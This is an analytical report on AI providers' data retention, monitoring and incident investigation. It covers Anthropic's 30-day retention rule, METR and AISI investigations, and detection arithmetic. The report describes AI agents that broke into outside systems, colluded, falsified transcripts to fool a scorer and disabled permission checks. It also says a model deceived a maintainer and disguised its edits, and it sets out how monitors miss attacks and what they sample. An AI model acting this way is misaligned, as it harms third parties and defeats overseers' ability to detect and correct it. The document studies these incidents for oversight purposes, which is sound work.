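METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an unredacted copy of the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall rating but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came from the deployments that Anthropic was not monitoring for sabotage, so it depended on customers noticing and disclosing serious incidents.

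METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that if text that could make the model misbehave spread to hundreds of copies of it over a few days, at least one human operator would probably come across the text. METR accepted this reasoning for use inside Anthropic but not for outside deployments. It dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report in March.

METR still had another objection after the revision. It wanted Anthropic to state that its assessment would need rethinking if another major AI developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included such a condition in its 2025 report. METR's monitoring advice, however, concerned Anthropic's own use, and recommended raising coverage of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%. Neither of METR's two recommendations for reducing risk would have extended monitoring to customers.

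#### Changes after February

By April, Anthropic had much of the coverage that METR wanted. One of its monitors read all responses with extended reasoning from the types of agent that most employees used. The April report left out the two routes through other organisations, because only a small group of customers had access to Mythos Preview.

The general release of Fable 5 in June brought these routes back. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the release created new pathways to harm but kept its rating at "very low". It added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work that could accelerate frontier AI development. The last of these may reduce opportunities for sabotage at rival developers by keeping Fable 5 away from their most sensitive work. But it only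 detects the type of work, so it would not reveal whether the model was doing that work honestly.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low" in its next full report, published on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the report's account of monitoring, which covered most internal users but led to human review of only about 50 sessions a week. The monitors were meant to flag serious violations of a user's intent, deliberate sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation. An auditor of customers' agents would also look for these signs, but the system applied to Anthropic's own staff. The company argued that outside use carried less risk because it was probably smaller in volume and more conservative.

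| Report in 2026 | Monitoring of Anthropic's own agents | Sessions people read each week | Treatment of outside deployments | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, Opus 4.6 | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of staff | About 20 | Assessed; no monitoring aimed at sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| April, Mythos Preview | Most agent use | About 50 | Left out because release was limited | Very low, but higher than before |
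| August, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Large amounts of agent use, with a newer monitoring model | About 50 | Assessed again; monitors covered internal users | Low |

Between February and August, Anthropic considerably improved the monitoring of its own agents, but little of that improvement extended to its customers' agents. Starting in June, the retention rule for Covered Models gave Anthropic 30 days of text from many outside sessions with its strongest models. Stored text makes an audit possible, but someone still has to run a monitor for misaligned actions and pay people to read what it flags.

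Other assessments have also focused on AI companies' internal use of agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was the only company report that explicitly discussed how misalignment might spread while a particular model was in use. OpenAI's August announcement was a partial exception because it covered misaligned actions by customers' agents.

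Privacy would limit outside audits even if providers wanted to start them. A small minority of Anthropic's own employees opted out of its Claude Code monitor in February, some because they worked with user data that required protections the monitor could not yet provide. Anthropic also acknowledged that privacy limits its ability to enforce the ban on using Claude to develop competing frontier models. Privacy therefore restricts auditing even without ZDR, though ZDR is the strictest form of that restriction. ZDR will matter more if providers begin to audit customers' agents, because ZDR customers would then miss a protection that others receive.

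### Flagged content that providers may keep

A defender of ZDR could reply that exceptions such as Anthropic's, which lets the company keep flagged sessions, already preserve the evidence that matters, because an auditor can judge a flagged session without records of the unflagged ones.

This reply works only if something flags the session, and providers built their existing flags to catch misuse. In February, Anthropic described automatic systems that screen for misuse such as the development of biological weapons, and noted that they did not target sabotage by the model. Its published findings about customers also emphasize misuse. For example, its September threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) tracks groups of people who abuse its models.

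The two kinds of harm overlap. A misaligned agent that broke into another company's network would look much like a criminal using the model, and a cybersecurity classifier might well flag it. Anthropic could then keep the session and audit it. The exception therefore preserves evidence of misaligned actions that look like misuse, but not of those that look like ordinary work, such as deleting the insurer's table.

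Misuse classifiers can also fail to run, in which case an exception for flagged content does not help because they flag nothing. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover its contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Although this was not customer traffic, the gap shows that a company can believe a safeguard is in place while some of its traffic bypasses it.

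Anthropic could try to close the gap by running a sabotage monitor on ZDR traffic and keeping whatever it flags. The company's exception for preventing harm may be broad enough to allow this, but it would then cover a great deal of innocent work. In the illustrative example, a provider that kept every flagged session for two years would eventually hold about 1.46 million sessions if each flag came from a different one, and fewer than 1,200 would contain a harmful action. Customers who had paid for zero retention might reasonably object. A second automated stage that discarded 95% of the flags before storage would reduce the total to about 73,000, but the provider would also lose the text of any harmful session discarded by mistake.

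## Can an incident be investigated when the provider kept no transcripts?

Suppose the insurer finds that its table of policyholders' accounts is gone and that its coding agent ran the command that deleted it. An investigator would need to answer five questions:

- What happened, and in what order?
- How far did the damage spread?
- Why did the model do it?
- Did it conceal anything?
- Has the same thing happened elsewhere?

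After an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, METR proposed a longer list of questions. According to The Decoder, they included which safeguards were active, whether several copies of a model colluded, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The provider needs to know why the incident happened because it is the one that can retrain the model, whereas the insurer mainly needs to know what it has lost.

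Two investigations in 2026 used transcripts to help answer many of these questions. Both concerned tests that the AI companies had recorded, not customers' work under ZDR. They therefore show only indirectly what investigators would lose under ZDR, through the findings that nobody could have reached without transcripts.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

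OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, so the investigators could follow a stolen password or a new technique from the agent that found it to the hundreds that used it.

The agents' reasoning showed that most were more interested in how OpenAI scored the test than in the answers, though an observer might have guessed otherwise because they copied private datasets. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a dishonest solution. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and judged this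 the main motive of about 60. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, but Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have revealed the agents' mistaken belief about OpenAI's scoring.

METR found that the agents worked hard to falsify their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of tool use. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although some gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

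The quality of these answers depended on how complete the records were. METR started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. At first the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a project stage. With the larger set they discovered that it was an agent's name, and that a successor with the same name had directed much of the work. They had far less evidence about the preceding weeks, because OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the affected software. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was not missing any critical steps. An outside investigator of a ZDR deployment might have to rely on such assurances for the whole incident.

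Even a nearly complete record left doubts. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made errors, some of which took the investigators a long time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

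### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The review had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

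The fourth incident happened in January, about seven months before Anthropic discovered it. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it would have had no transcript of the incident to review.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models had acted as they did. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it blamed two faults in the models. One was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' statements about what they believed.

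Experiments on the transcripts were central to this change. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding conversation, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation led it to explain the evidence away.

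Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified the company it was attacking as real but treated the attack as permitted. Anthropic replayed part of the transcript, both unaltered and with small changes. The model continued to act against the company in about 69% of the unaltered replays. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, but adding a notice that access was forbidden cut it to about 23%. The two models had done similar things for different reasons, so a developer might need to train them differently.

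Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents. A negative finding like this needs an especially complete record, because a missing hour could contain an action that contradicts it. Anthropic was also judging its own product. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will also depend on the transcripts.

### When another party holds the record

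The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff soon discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project, and they stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert.

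AISI then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

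Anthropic had not reviewed these transcripts when it published its risk report on 14 August. It was analysing the incident by the end of that month, and in September it still planned to assess the transcripts for misalignment. This mattered because Mythos 5 deceived people and disguised what it had done in AISI's case, whereas in Anthropic's own case it was reckless but hid nothing. A provider that knew only about its own case would have thought too well of its model.

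A ZDR customer could hold equally important evidence, but few customers are as well prepared as AISI. AISI's security team was watching the network, its staff knew how to read transcripts, and it had a public duty to report its findings. Even so, it could not determine when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### What other records can show

Without a copy at the provider, an investigator has to combine records that different organisations made for other purposes.

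| Record | Usual holder | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript on the programmer's machine | Customer | Almost everything the provider's copy would | Software may delete it within weeks, and the agent may be able to alter it |
| Database, server and tool logs | Customer | Which commands ran, and when | They may name the programmer's account rather than the agent |
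| Network logs | Customer | Which outside systems the agent contacted | They often omit the content |
| Code history | Customer or code-hosting company | What changed in the software | The agent may have written the descriptions |
| Logs of an outside victim | Victim | What the agent did there | The victim may not know whose agent it was |
| Metadata | Provider | When the account was active, and any flags | It does not include the text |

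#### What happened, and how far it spread

These records are most useful for establishing the sequence of events. The insurer's database log may give the exact time and wording of the deletion command, and a backup would show which accounts the table had contained. METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in. A system's log can be more reliable than a transcript, because a transcript contains only what the agent's tools reported, and some OpenAI agents had learned to falsify those reports.

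Logs that the agent can edit are less reliable. Some of the OpenAI agents edited the logs in their own working environment. The edits did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. A transcript on a programmer's disk lacks that protection if the agent can change files there. An investigator could compare it with the provider's copy under ordinary retention, but under ZDR it may be the only copy unless the customer also sends its logs to a system that the agent cannot write to.

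Network and access logs can show whether the agent went on from the billing database to other systems. In AISI's case, a network alert led staff to look at what the agent had been doing, and they found the malicious change. The alert alone would not have shown them the 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs.

#### Whether the model concealed anything

An investigator can compare what the agent told the programmer with what the logs show. If the agent reported a successful bug fix and did not mention the missing table, its report was misleading. Code history can also preserve such evidence. METR found a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. An agent had labelled the change as temporary diagnostics, but anyone who understood the code could see that the label was false.

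Other signs are ambiguous. An agent might delete a log file to hide its actions or to free up disk space, and the file is missing either way. Without the transcript, an investigator may be able to show that an agent hid something, but can hardly rule it out.

#### Whether it has happened elsewhere

The insurer cannot see other companies' sessions, so the provider would have to answer this question by looking for similar metadata in other accounts. The search would depend on the accuracy of the monitor that produced the flags. When Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic discovered this weakness because it still had the text, whereas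 the original scores alone would have shown almost no sign of a problem.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers did much better, flagging more than 40% of the model's turns in each of the three incidents that Anthropic tested. A single flag is enough to end a session, so Anthropic would probably have stopped a similar break-in at a customer. It could also have kept the flagged session, even under ZDR.

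#### Why the model did it

Why an agent acted is the hardest part to recover, because the same actions can have several explanations. The insurer's agent might have mistaken the table for test data, followed an instruction an outsider had planted in a file, or meant to cause damage. The database log would be identical in all three cases. The investigator can still check the files for a planted instruction, but only the transcript is likely to show whether the agent read the instruction and how it interpreted it.

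Even a customer that kept its transcript may have less of the model's reasoning than the provider would have had. Developers treat raw reasoning as commercially sensitive, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts.

Asking the model for an explanation afterwards does not help much, because a new session has no memory of the old one and its answer would be a guess. With a transcript, Anthropic could replay the session to a chosen point and question the model there. The answers still varied with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question promised that the operators would not read the reply.

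### Re-running the task

An investigator who has no transcript can give the same model the same task and see whether it misbehaves again. The insurer could restore its code and database from backups, repeat the programmer's instruction in an isolated copy of the system, and record everything. If the model repeated the deletion, the recording would be useful evidence and would include the model's new reasoning, although the reason for the original deletion might have been different. If the model did not repeat it, that would prove much less, because a re-run can differ from the original in several ways.

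A model's output is partly random, so a small difference early in a session can send the agent down another path. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognised that it had broken into a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The model may have stopped by chance in the original session, which Anthropic could not have learned from that session alone.

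The same arithmetic applies to harmful behaviour. If an agent deleted the table in 5.5% of re-runs, an investigator who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of never seeing it, and would need 53 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic was also able to start just before the behaviour, more than 1,200 actions into the session. Without a transcript, an investigator must start from the beginning and hope that the agent reaches a similar point.

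Repeating a test may also fail to reproduce an incident if the agent's surroundings are different. That research model began looking at other companies' systems only after its assigned target shut down automatically, 24 hours into the test. Someone who repeated the test without the shutdown might have seen nothing unusual. The OpenAI agents learned from hundreds of others running at the same time, so repeating one agent's task alone would have left out much of what influenced it.

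The model itself may no longer be available. OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it, so METR could not question it or run it again. A customer faces a similar problem when its provider retires a model.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises the re-run as a test. Anthropic ran a simulated version of its incidents 150 times with Mythos 5, which took a severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. In all of those, the model correctly thought that at least part of the situation was fake, so Anthropic was cautious about how far the results applied to real systems. Anthropic also needed the original transcripts to know what to simulate. It had never before tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

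### Voluntary sharing and legal holds

The simplest remedy is for the customer to give the provider its own transcript. ZDR does not prevent this, and a company whose agent has destroyed its data has a good reason to ask for help. But the transcript may contain the confidential material that led the company to choose ZDR. If the agent harmed somebody else, sharing the transcript could also expose the customer to a lawsuit.

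METR's arrangement with OpenAI suggests one way to limit the exposure. The investigators read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR kept the right to tell readers whether the redactions had affected its conclusions. A customer could offer a provider's staff similar access without letting them keep a copy. Such arrangements still depend on goodwill. METR acknowledged that it was aware, while writing and editing its report, that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

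The customer also has to share the transcript before it is deleted. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so a customer that discovered an incident seven months later, as Anthropic did, would have nothing to share unless it had changed the setting or kept a backup. A contract could require the customer to preserve the relevant sessions as soon as either side suspects a serious incident. This would leave ordinary sessions private, but it would not help if nobody noticed the incident in time.

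A legal hold, such as the 2025 order against OpenAI, has the same limitation because a provider cannot preserve a session it never stored. The provider might have to keep the insurer's later sessions, which would help only if the agent misbehaved again. An order to the insurer could be more useful because it would cover any local transcripts, system logs and backups that still existed.

Public authorities would face the same problem. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions about the break-ins that Anthropic had not fully answered, including what prompts the models had received, what their reasoning showed, and whether the three incidents first reported were the only ones. Anthropic had the records to investigate these questions, and the records did contain a fourth incident. If Congress asked the same questions about an agent working under ZDR, the provider might have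 to refer lawmakers to the customer.

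## Can attacks be found after the event without stored records?

Finding an attack afterwards depends on stored records even more than investigating a known incident does, because a customer that doesn't know about an attack has no reason to save its own copy of the session. Without records, a provider can still catch attacks that are obvious from a single request and follow up on victims' complaints. But it will mostly miss attacks made up of ordinary-looking requests, and it can't search old traffic when it learns of a new warning sign.

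### Attacks made of ordinary-looking requests

Cross-request detection works by combining weak evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning a break-in, who is twice as likely as an innocent user to ask certain questions, such as what a company's security software can detect. One such question doubles the odds to about 2 in 100,000, still far too low to act on. If each question were independent evidence, twenty would multiply the odds by about a million (2²⁰), making the account about 91% likely to belong to an attacker. The true probability would be lower because the questions are not independent: an honest security tester might ask all twenty. But a system that discards each request before processing the next cannot combine this evidence.

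Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes several real cases. A French advertising agency had Claude rewrite the same news stories in opposite political directions for different audiences. Each request looked like routine editing, and only a comparison of several would reveal the manipulation. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic noted that the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

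Stolen API keys create a similar problem. A key identifies the customer's software to the provider, so an intruder who steals one looks like the customer. One criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The provider can notice the theft by comparing new requests with the customer's usual ones. A request to probe a network would be normal from a security company but strange from the insurer's billing department. If the insurer has ZDR, the provider has no earlier requests to compare, and it doesn't store the thief's requests either.

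Anthropic gave stolen keys as a second reason for retention in its August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, the company had seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against customers' own systems, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Customers therefore have their own reason to want retention, since they would be the victims.

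Some attacks use many accounts. Anthropic reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A provider can detect part of such an attack without reading any text, because the accounts may share payment details or network addresses.

These cases all involve misuse. A misaligned model could produce a similar pattern if it misbehaved rarely but across many deployments. If a coding agent wrongly deleted a database table once in 100,000 sessions, most customers would never see it happen, and the insurer would probably treat its own loss as an isolated accident. Only the provider could connect the cases.

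### Searching old records for new signs

Stored records also let a provider correct its earlier mistakes. When Anthropic discovered that its contractors' traffic had bypassed the biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months, it could not look up what the classifiers would have flagged, because the setting that turned them off had also turned off that log. Instead, Anthropic ran a newer model over the transcripts it had retained from the traffic, which came to about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic could not have checked without the stored text, and with a 30-day retention window it could have checked only about the last of the eleven months.

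In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. People found out because the jobs were missing, but there might have been nothing to notice if the agent had copied a password instead.

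Retrospective searches intrude on privacy because they expose innocent work along with suspicious work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit.

### The operation against about 50 organisations

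The September threat report also covers an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students, targeted about 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, health care and finance, as well as government agencies in several regions. They took student data from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

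The operators divided the work into separate streams for gathering information about foreign governments, looking for flaws in security products, and attempting break-ins. They saved target lists and instructions between sessions, and parts of the operation kept running while they were away. Someone who read only one session might have taken the operator for a student researching software flaws.

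Anthropic wrote that it identified and investigated the operation, banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It did not say whether the first clue came from a classifier, a search of stored transcripts or an outside tip. To count the targets and work out how the streams fitted together, its investigators almost certainly had to read and compare many sessions. Under ZDR, they could have done this only with sessions that Anthropic's systems had flagged and kept. The case is therefore good evidence that stored records help a provider measure an operation, but weaker evidence that they help discover one.

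Anthropic did explain how it discovered some of the others. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In another case, a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application, which led Anthropic to a covert platform for virus researchers. Neither discovery began with a search of stored records, though both times Anthropic then had to investigate what else the users had done.

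### Would anyone notice repeated attempts?

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would usually attack more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors can see them, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that people could then limit the damage. Anthropic made this argument about reversible harm from its own internal use. The argument's strength depends on how much of the activity the monitors can read.

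Suppose an offline monitor catches 20% of the attempts it can read, and a misaligned model makes ten attempts. If the monitor can read all ten and its chances of catching each one are independent, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one. If ZDR leaves each attempt with only a 30% chance of being readable, the chance of catching any particular attempt falls to 6% (0.2 × 0.3), and the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls to about 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). The model would have to make about 36 attempts before the monitor again had an 89% chance.

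The 46% figure assumes that readable and unreadable attempts are mixed at random, which roughly fits a fault that appears in many customers' deployments. But ZDR applies to a customer as a whole, so if all ten attempts happen at one company, the monitor can read either all of them or none. The last column of the table shows the average for a company chosen at random when 30% of companies allow retention.

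| Attempts | Everything readable | 30% readable, attempts spread over many customers | 30% of customers readable, all attempts at one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 67% | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% | 27% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 30% |

When the attempts are all concentrated at one customer, the average chance of detection cannot exceed 30%, however many there are. If the insurer has ZDR, the chance of detection there is zero. The insurer might still benefit if the same fault appeared at a customer that allowed retention and the provider then fixed the model.

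The monitor's mistakes may not be independent either. If a monitor misreads one attack, it may misread the next for the same reason, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as a simulation. At the extreme, a monitor might recognise a fifth of all types of attack and always miss the rest. It would then have a 20% chance of catching at least one of ten attacks of the same type, no better than its chance of catching a single attack. Stored records are especially useful here because engineers who discover what the monitor misses can correct it and run it over the old attempts.

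According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's monitor that read both prompts and outputs sampled 25% of potentially consequential actions by its most common internal coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involved tools. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests happened on the traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. At that sampling rate, and with the 20% catch rate assumed above, a monitor would have a 0.4% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts.

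Mowshowitz cited the break-ins as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it found them only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also doubted that the dangerous kind of misalignment would look different from the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. The break-ins weaken Anthropic's argument that its monitors would catch repeated attempts, but they also support keeping records, because Anthropic found them in stored transcripts.

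None of this helps much against a model that acts only once. In the example, a single attempt escapes the monitor 80% of the time even with full coverage. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in its pilot risk report that its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions than about harm that required sustained, reliable effort.

### How long do records need to last?

A later search can succeed only if the records still exist when somebody has a reason to search. Suppose people take 20 days on average to discover an attack, and are equally likely to discover it on any day while it remains hidden. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of discovering the attack within *w* days is 1 − e^(−*w*/20). Records kept for 30 days would still exist at discovery in 78% of cases, and records kept for 7 days in 30%.

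The average of 20 days is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Average time to discovery | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 30% | 78% | 99% |
| 60 days | 11% | 39% | 78% |
| 200 days | 3% | 14% | 36% |

These figures are for a single event. In a campaign that lasts for weeks, the provider may still have records of the latest steps but have already deleted records of the first ones, which often explain how the attacker got in.

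Actual detection delays span much of this range. Criminals used the stolen key for three weeks, and a 30-day window would have kept the full record of that use if somebody had noticed within about nine days of the last use. Under the same window, the records of Anthropic's January break-in would have been gone by the time the company found it seven months later.

Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days for its strongest models. Its announcement of the replacement system, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, refers only to "a meaningful period of time". The simplest explanation may be that 30 days was already its ordinary limit for API customers. The choice is reasonable if discovery takes about 20 days on average. In that case, extending the window from 7 days to 30 would save the record in 48 more cases out of 100, while extending it to 90 would save only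 21 more and triple the amount of confidential text in storage.

### The 30-day rule and its reception

The rule Anthropic introduced on 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mainly affected customers with ZDR, because the company already kept other customers' data. It applied on every platform that offered the models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep ZDR for Anthropic's other models, and they could turn on retention for one workspace, a separately managed part of their account, without changing the rest.

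Anthropic said it wanted the records to look for patterns of misuse, and it promised limits on their use. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. Approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, but they cannot alter the log of their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, with its usual exceptions for flagged content and legal requirements.

Some security chiefs welcomed the rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of the company's June help page, includes supportive statements from Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose these statements, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general think. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

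Anthropic later summarised the practical objections of customers in regulated industries. If a bank lets another company store its data, it may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms also have rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. These firms accepted that a person should check a flag, but they wanted one of their own employees to do it, with the right training and clearance. They could learn from Anthropic's access log that an outsider had read a document, but only after the disclosure had happened.

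The rule was meant to improve safety, but it also reduced what outsiders could learn about the model by preventing an independent test. The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether AI systems can learn and adapt, and it keeps some tasks private so that developers cannot prepare their models for them. It requires a ZDR agreement from every provider it tests, and it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 to avoid exposing its private tasks. Anthropic's promise not to train on retained data would not have fully removed the risk, because the foundation could not check it and any stored copy might leak.

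In the August risk report, Axios reported, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The company still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI, by contrast, promised within a week to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. Its announcement criticised recent requirements that customers let their provider retain sensitive content, though it named no rival, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that risks often emerge only over several interactions. For example, somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing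 would also analyse such interactions together, using text stored by the customer or by OpenAI under keys that the customer controls. Both companies therefore wanted somebody to keep records, but they differed over who should hold them and who could read them.

News of a concession by Anthropic, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, came out the day after OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic confirmed it on 1 September when it released Fable 5.1. The system still requires records to be kept for 30 days but lets eligible customers hold them themselves. The Stack suggested that customers put off by the June policy might want to try the new model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank had helped shape the system because its industry needed it.

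Competition cannot fully explain the change, even though the timing makes it look like a response to OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reported that Anthropic had been developing the option with customers for months. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

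### Was the rule justified?

The case for keeping some kind of record is strong. Attackers spread their work over many requests, and Anthropic caught several thefts of customers' keys only by reading those requests together. OpenAI's agreement carries some weight because the company was conceding a weakness in the ZDR service it already sold.

The case for having Anthropic hold those records is weaker. The misuse in its September threat report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, for which ZDR remained available. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, Anthropic found no such cases on Fable or Mythos. It credited the extra safeguards on those models, but Fable 5 had also been public for less than three months, and only selected partners could use Mythos. Anthropic therefore applied the rule to the models that could do the most damage, using evidence from models that the rule did not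 cover. The precaution is defensible, because waiting for a serious attack involving the strongest models would have been reckless. But Anthropic has not published how many attacks it would have missed without the records, so customers cannot weigh the benefit against the drawbacks for them.

In June, Anthropic had no finished system for monitoring records in customers' own storage. To analyse requests together from the first day, it had to hold the text itself or delay the release, which supports the rule as a temporary measure. The September concession suggests that Anthropic no longer thinks it must hold the text itself, as long as its software can still read it.

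The rule helped with AI control less than it helped prevent misuse, which was its stated purpose in June. Anthropic's September announcement also mentioned "autonomous misbehavior," but the signals it listed for detection were attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities and evidence of stolen credentials.

### Could checks on single requests be enough?

Checking a single request can also reveal earlier activity in the session, because an agent's later requests usually repeat what came before. The operators who targeted 50 organisations also carried their target lists and instructions from one session to the next. A single request containing those notes might have exposed much of the campaign to a classifier.

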